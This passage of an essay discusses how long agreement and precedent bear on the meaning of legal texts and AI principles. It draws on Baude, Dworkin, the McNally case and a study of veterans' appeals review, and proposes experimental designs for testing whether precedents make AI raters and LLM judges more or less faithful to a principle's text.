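So far, long agreement has counted only as evidence of what a text means, often weak evidence. On another view, agreement can help give the text its meaning. William Baude defends a version of this view in *Constitutional Liquidation* (2019), which reconstructs an idea of James Madison's. Madison wrote in 1788 that all new laws are more or less obscure until a series of discussions and decisions has "liquidated" (an old word for "clarified") their meaning.

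Baude sets three conditions. The text must be unclear, because practice can't override a clear one. There must be a course of deliberate practice, in which people act on a considered view of what the text means rather than just repeat what is convenient. And the practice must lead to a settlement that the losing side comes to accept and the public endorses. Madison opposed a national bank as unconstitutional in 1791, but as president in 1816 he signed a bill creating one, because he thought long acceptance had settled the question.

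Baude writes about the Constitution, which is very hard to amend. Congress can correct a misread statute with an ordinary law, so there is less need for practice to settle what a statute means. His conditions are still a useful test for the two lines of decisions.

The harm test fails it. "Confidential" was unclear in some respects, and the majority left open whether the government must always promise secrecy. But uncertainty about which of several meanings a word has doesn't justify a meaning outside that range, and all nine justices placed "substantial competitive harm" outside it. The D.C. Circuit had reasoned its way to the test, so the practice began deliberately, even if some of the later decisions were routine. There was no settlement, because forty-five years of use had not brought those who disagreed to accept the test. Commentators, judges and members of the Supreme Court had criticised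 it, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the D.C. Circuit itself had abandoned half of it.

The appeals courts' reading of the mail-fraud statute comes much closer. White himself treated the text as unclear, since he used a rule for choosing between two rational readings. The practice was deliberate, at least where judges considered and rejected the argument that nobody had lost any money. Stevens nearly claimed a liquidation when he wrote that any ambiguity in the word "defraud" had been "removed by judicial construction long ago".

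It is doubtful that the practice met the condition of being settled. The circuits were unanimous that the crime extended beyond money and property, but they were not clear about how far. Stevens conceded that some applications had been "overly expansive" and that the courts had struggled to say when unethical conduct became criminal. The practice may therefore have settled that the statute protected some intangible rights, but not which ones. The Supreme Court had declined to hear several of the cases, including one against a governor of Maryland, but that isn't a ruling that the lower courts were right. If Section 1346 counts as a public endorsement, it came a year after the Court had rejected the reading.

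Baude's conditions don't address a difficulty in criminal law, where people should be able to find out what the law forbids before they act. White took this to mean that judges may not extend a crime beyond what the statute plainly covers, however many of them agree. Stevens thought that decades of convictions had given officials enough warning. If he was right, agreement can supply the fair notice that an unclear text lacks, even if the agreed reading was not originally the best one. Fairness to the people who relied on a shared reading is a good reason to keep it, but it doesn't show what the words mean.

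LLM judges would have trouble meeting these conditions. A model that copies the label from a similar past case has not deliberated about the principle, and a model that cannot object to a reading cannot accept it as settled. A developer could still use the conditions to decide which precedents to give weight, by recording for each one whether the text was unclear, who considered it, and whether anyone who disagreed was later persuaded.

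### Precedent as part of the meaning

Caputo (2026) makes a more ambitious argument in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, which compares the training of AI models with the work of judges and draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Caputo begins with a simplified picture of judging, in which a judge starts from the rule and then looks for patterns in the cases that have applied it. Those cases make the rule's full meaning clearer, as judges encounter its ambiguities and resolve them. If the past cases support several answers equally well, the judge chooses between them by appealing to justice, policy or principle.

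Dworkin's theory, interpretivism, holds that the law is whatever follows from the principles that best fit and justify the whole legal record, including past decisions. On this view, asking what the text of the mail-fraud statute required in 1987, apart from the decisions applying it, leaves out some of the law. Likewise, a rater who follows good precedents may read a principle more faithfully than one who looks only at its words.

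The argument weakens any simple contrast between following the text and following the file of past decisions, and it explains why the lawyers who disagreed about talking points could not have settled the matter by rereading the Freedom of Information Act. But it doesn't make agreement sufficient to show that a reading is correct. An interpretation has to justify past decisions as well as fit them, and Dworkin allowed that some past decisions are mistakes. The harm test fitted most of the appeals decisions after 1974 almost perfectly, because those decisions had applied it. Its justification was weak, and even Breyer, the justice most sympathetic to some form of harm requirement, found it inadequate.

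In *McNally*, an interpretivist could reasonably side with Stevens. His reading fitted the appeals decisions, and he could justify it by the principle that Congress wanted to keep every kind of fraud out of the post. White could answer with the principle that no one should go to prison under an unclear statute. Under interpretivism, judges argue about principles instead of dictionary definitions, and two judges who weigh those principles differently will still disagree.

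Under interpretivism, a precedent also needs more than many AI systems provide. As Caputo describes it, judges give reasons for their decisions, and later judges use those reasons to work out how far each decision extends. The refund precedents and the Reddit precedents from *Case Law Grounding* recorded decisions without reasons. A rater can follow or reject a label given without reasons, but can't tell whether the person who assigned it was applying a principle, making a mistake or settling a point that the text had left open.

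## How an independent reading is set up, and how it can fail

The Supreme Court could correct the circuits because their precedents did not bind it. A developer has no such court, but it can arrange an independent reading, in which people label cases from the principle's text without seeing the precedents or the other raters' labels. Such a check can fail. For years, staff lawyers at a US agency reviewed a random sample of its decisions, and the agency reported that more than nine in ten contained no error. But the reviewed decisions did no better in court than the others.

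The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans who have been refused benefits, mostly disability compensation, by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Its reviewers read draft decisions, and when they found a legal error they sent the judge a memorandum suggesting a correction. The Board picked 5% to 10% of drafts at random for review, so Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, treated the programme as a natural experiment, using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. If the reviews had worked, reviewed decisions should have led to fewer appeals than unreviewed ones, and the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims should have sent fewer of them back. Ho and colleagues found no appreciable effect on either.

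The Board meanwhile reported accuracy rates of 91% to 95%, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. When veterans appealed decisions in which the reviewers had found no error, the court sent back about three-quarters of them. The reviewers identified defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions.

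Ho and colleagues argue from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The Board's performance measure was the share of drafts without errors, so every error its reviewers recorded made the Board look worse. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, the same researchers (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues) conclude that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. Ames, who had run the review office, called the accuracy rate "an essentially arbitrary number" in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*.

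The reviewers also used a narrow definition of an error. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testified to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a federal watchdog, that they counted only errors they considered "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' discretion. Most of the office's attorneys and its chief had to agree before the office reported an error to a judge. Under that rule, a decision counted as correct if the reviewers were split on it. But about three-quarters of the court's reasons for sending cases back concerned poorly explained findings, and lawyers can nearly always debate whether an explanation is good enough.

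GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) had found the opposite fault, that the Board understated its accuracy by counting errors that would not have led the court to reverse a decision or send it back. In December 2024 the Board changed the figure's name from "accuracy rate" to the more modest "quality assurance rate", according to an updated web page for GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023).

### The decisions that veterans appealed

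The court's figures are also easy to misuse, because veterans choose which decisions to appeal. The Board told GAO that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions. If they appealed exactly 8% and the court sent back 80% of those, roughly the rate GAO found, the court would have objected to 6.4% of all the Board's decisions. Even if the court were always right, the true error rate could be anywhere from 6.4%, if every unappealed decision was sound, to 98.4%, if none was. In fiscal year 2022, the Board's reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts, or 8.1%, which is within that range and so doesn't contradict the court's figures.

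Sending a case back also doesn't mean that the veteran should have won. The Board pointed out that most returned cases come from joint motions, in which the veteran's representative and the department's lawyers agree to send the case back and the court's clerk approves it. The court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. According to court officials, though, the joint motions generally involve an admission that the department made a mistake or needs more information.

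The study's main result, that reviewed drafts did no better than unreviewed ones, doesn't depend on who appeals, because both groups of drafts came from the same pool and the same kinds of veterans decided whether to appeal them. The one-sixth figure comes only from appealed decisions, but it compares two readers of the same documents. It shows that a verdict of "no error" from inside the agency was a very poor guide to what an outside reader would find, though it doesn't prove that the court's standard was better.

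### Setting up the comparison

A developer that wants to know how its precedents affect the way raters apply a principle needs three sets of labels for the same cases: one from raters who see only the principle, one from raters who also see the precedents, and one from reviewers who set the reference labels.

1. Set aside the test cases before anyone chooses the precedents. Some should be a random sample of ordinary use, and others should be close calls, with results reported separately for each. Cases on which raters split are good candidates for close calls, but the random sample is still necessary, because a misreading that everybody shares produces no split. Near-copies of a precedent don't belong in the test, since a rater can get them right without reading the principle.

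2. Assign the raters at random to see the text alone or the text with the precedents. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the precedents with the effect of practice. If the raters are LLM judges, each model can work under both conditions, as long as it starts every case afresh.

3. Give the reviewers the whole document and the cases, and nothing else. They should not know what the raters decided, which cases the developer considers hard or what result it hopes for. The three annotators in the refund experiment worked in much this way. The developer should also make sure that nobody's bonus depends on the outcome, which was roughly the Board's problem.

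4. Let the reviewers answer "undecided by the text", and have them write down the two readings that the words allow. Without this option they have to guess, and their guesses become the reference labels. The option can also hide mistakes. A reviewer who chooses it whenever somebody might object is using the Board's "undebatable" standard and will find very few errors, so the developer should report how often each reviewer chose it.

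5. Record each reviewer's labels before any discussion, and publish how often they agreed. If two reviewers initially agreed on 75% of the cases, a rater who departs from the final label on one of the others has departed from a negotiated answer. The original labels are worth keeping safe. The Board had lost its raw error data for two of the four years that GAO examined, so GAO couldn't verify the accuracy rates for those years.

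6. Give a further group of raters a file with some labels deliberately reversed, choosing precedents on which the reviewers all agreed. If the raters' labels on the test cases follow the reversed ones, then at least some of what the correct file achieved was copying.

The reviewers could themselves be language models, which would be much cheaper, but they may share the errors of the models they are checking.

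### An example with 100 cases

Suppose a principle requires an AI agent to "warn the user before taking an action that cannot be undone". The developer sets aside 100 cases. In 70, the answer is clear, such as when the agent permanently deletes a folder without a warning. In another 20, the agent sends an email without a warning. The reviewers label these as violations because nobody can unsend an email that someone has read. In the last 10, the agent moves files to a recycling bin that empties itself after 30 days, and the reviewers label these "undecided by the text".

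The file of precedents includes an unannounced email, marked "compliant" because the labeller thought the user could always send a correction, and a file in a recycling bin, also marked "compliant". Two raters work from the text alone, and two others also see the precedents. The table shows how many cases each pair agreed on and the average number of labels per rater that matched the reviewers'.

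| Cases | Agreed, text only | Agreed, with precedents | Matched reviewers, text only | Matched reviewers, with precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 plain | 66 | 68 | 68 | 69 |
| 20 emails | 10 | 18 | 13 | 2 |
| 10 recycling bins | 5 | 10 | no reference | no reference |
| All | 81 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 81 of 90 | 71 of 90 |

Agreement rises from 81% to 96%, while faithfulness, measured on the 90 cases that the text decides, falls from 90% to 79%. Some of the rise is harmless, since the raters have only taken a convention on the recycling bins from the file. The drop in faithfulness comes from the 20 emails, which all depend on the same question. It is therefore evidence of a single misreading, and correcting one precedent might remove it.

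The result also depends heavily on the reviewers. If they had considered the emails undecided too, only the 70 plain cases would have had reference labels, and faithfulness would have risen from 97% to 99%. The same raters' labels would then have counted as a success for the precedents. The reviewers therefore need to give their reasons, so that the developer can read why they thought a correction doesn't undo an email and judge whether that answer comes from the text.

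A group with reversed labels would help show whether raters are following the file or the principle. Suppose its file marks the email "violation" and a permanently deleted folder "compliant". If the raters now fail 18 of the 20 emails, their faithfulness on those cases will look excellent, but they may only have followed the file again. If they also begin to pass permanent deletions, they are following the file even where the principle is clear.

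Agreement and faithfulness can move in four combinations:

| Agreement | Faithfulness | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The precedents corrected mistakes, or supplied correct labels to copy |
| Rises | Falls | The raters adopted the same misreading |
| Falls | Rises | Some raters gave up a misreading that all of them had shared |
| Falls | Falls | The precedents conflict, or the raters can't tell how far each one extends |

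A developer would normally welcome the first combination, and probably should, but only the reversed labels can show how much of the improvement comes from copying. Copying correct labels may do no harm on familiar cases, but it will fail when a new case resembles an old one and needs the opposite label.

A developer is most likely to mishandle the third combination. Suppose five raters all wrongly think that sending an email can be undone, and a good precedent changes the minds of three. Accuracy on the emails rises from 0% to 60%, but agreement falls from 100% to 40%, because only four of the ten pairs of raters still match. A developer who looked only at agreement would delete the precedent, even though it had made the raters more accurate.

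### Changing the principle to see whether the labels move

Reviewers cost money, and they can misread the principle in the same way the raters do. A cheaper test is to change what the principle means, keep the cases and precedents the same, and see whether the labels change.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on seven LLM judges, but edited the material being judged and kept the criterion fixed. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin. Extending the claim to all basins should change the verdict, and so should replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves", but changing the formatting or clause order should not.

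The researchers measured stability (S), the probability that a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that leaves the correct verdict the same, and responsiveness (R), the probability that it changes its verdict after an edit that changes the correct one. An ideal judge would score 1 on both. On average, the seven judges scored 0.945 for stability but 0.319 for responsiveness, so they missed about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdicts. They changed their verdicts after 44.5% of the edits that extended a claim to a neighbouring domain and 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may".

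These figures depend partly on a cut-off. Chen and colleagues had each judge give a graded score, turned the scores into verdicts themselves, and compared the judges at cut-offs where stability was at least 0.90. A more sensitive cut-off would catch more of the real changes but also react to more of the irrelevant ones, so stability and responsiveness have to be considered together. A judge that passes everything has a stability of 1 and a responsiveness of 0, and two such judges would agree on every case.

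To test a principle, the developer can keep the agent's actions fixed and replace "an action that cannot be undone" with "an action that costs the user money". Suppose 40 of the 70 plain cases are permanent deletions without a warning. They violate the original principle but clearly comply with the new one, because deleting a folder costs the user no money. If raters with only the text change 38 of the 40 labels, their responsiveness is 0.95. If raters who also have the old precedents change only 10, their responsiveness is 0.25, and the precedents are determining most of their labels in those cases. To check stability, the developer can write a second version that replaces "cannot be undone" with "is irreversible", which should change no labels.

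A rater who sees a rule that contradicts every precedent might reasonably suspect a typing error. The instructions should therefore state that the text takes priority over the precedents, and the changed rule should be one that somebody could plausibly have written. Each human rater should see only one version of the rule, because seeing both would reveal what the test is about. A language model may remember a published principle from its training and apply that instead of the changed version. If so, the labels will stay the same even in the group without precedents, and the developer will know that the precedents aren't the cause.

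Passing the test shows only that the words affect the labels. A rater who thinks that emails can be undone could still pass by dropping the old principle and applying the new one perfectly. With subtler edits, people again have to decide what has changed. Chen and colleagues had three annotators check each edit without knowing which sentence was the original, and had to discard two kinds of supposedly harmless edit because the annotators disagreed about them. When an edit made a description more precise, one annotator thought the sentence claimed more in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never did.

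### Drafters, experts and crowd workers

The choice of reviewers can matter more than how well they agree. In Narayanan's SummEval comparison, one judge's scores correlated moderately with those of three experts and hardly at all with those of five crowd workers, although both panels rated the same summaries under the same instructions.

The crowd workers were consistent with one another, so carelessness doesn't explain their disagreement with the judge. Each worker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. For coherence, the reliability of the crowd's average was 0.83, slightly higher than the experts' 0.79. A weak judge doesn't explain the disagreement either. As Narayanan moved from the smallest model in the family to one 64 times larger, the judge's average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd never exceeded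 0.06. The experts' own average predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did.

The panels seem to have measured different things. Differences between the systems that wrote the summaries explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, no more than chance would produce. The crowd's scores depended more on which news article was being summarized. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause, and the experts had also seen one another's scores before finishing. The comparison doesn't show that either panel was right. Either panel would have passed a check on its own agreement, so a developer who hired only the crowd workers would have had a reliable reference and no sign that experts would have given a different one.

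Neither panel had written the scoring instructions, so the study doesn't show how drafters would have compared. Drafters know what they were trying to achieve, but they may read into a sentence something they meant to write and didn't, or discover that they never agreed about it. A drafter who has seen the precedents may quietly revise the intention to fit them. An organisation that grades its own rule also has some of the Board's incentive to find it clear.

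Outside experts can show what the published text conveys to a careful reader who has only the text, as most users and any regulator do, but they can't report what the drafters intended. Their reading may differ from the drafters' because the two groups have different habits, as suggested by the survey finding that congressional staff rarely open a dictionary.

Both groups are therefore worth asking separately. If the outsiders and the drafters agree that sending an email cannot be undone, but the raters think otherwise, the raters have probably misread the principle. If the outsiders agree with one another but the drafters meant something else, the sentence doesn't convey what they intended, and the remedy is to rewrite it. Training raters to give the drafters' answer would raise agreement but leave the public with a misleading text. If the drafters disagree, they may have had no shared intention,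 and someone with authority has to choose a meaning.

The developer should ask each drafter what they meant when they wrote the principle and, separately, what they would like it to mean now. The second answer may be the better policy, but it should appear as a dated amendment so that nobody counts earlier labels as mistakes for not matching it.

### What Anthropic tells Claude about interpretation

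A review from the text alone suits some documents better than others. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to read unclear passages in the way that makes the document "the most coherent version of itself". Claude is to judge this from the text, Anthropic's explanations of its reasoning and its views about particular cases, and Claude's understanding of Anthropic's broader intentions.

Reviewers who saw only one sentence of the constitution would therefore be using a narrower method than Anthropic asked for. They need at least the whole document, which contains many of the explanations. Even then, they may answer "undecided by the text" where Anthropic would expect its wider reasons to settle the case. Reviewers who follow Anthropic's method will probably leave fewer cases undecided, but they may also disagree more, because people can have different ideas of what makes a long document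 coherent.

The reference to particular cases gives some precedents a claim to authority. If Anthropic has considered a case and explained its view, a rater who follows that view is following the constitution, even if an outsider with only the text would have labelled the case differently. The file has to show which precedents Anthropic decided so that raters can recognise them.

A developer with a constitution like Anthropic's could commission two readings. One group of reviewers would see only the public constitution, and the other would also see the developer's explanations and the cases it had already decided. Neither group would see the raters' labels. Where the groups differ, the result depends on material the public can't see, as it did with Meta's lost guidance. Some of those differences may be legitimate clarifications. Others may be conflicts, and Anthropic gives its constitution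 final authority over any guideline that contradicts it. Finding those conflicts requires reviewers who have read the constitution without seeing the guidelines.
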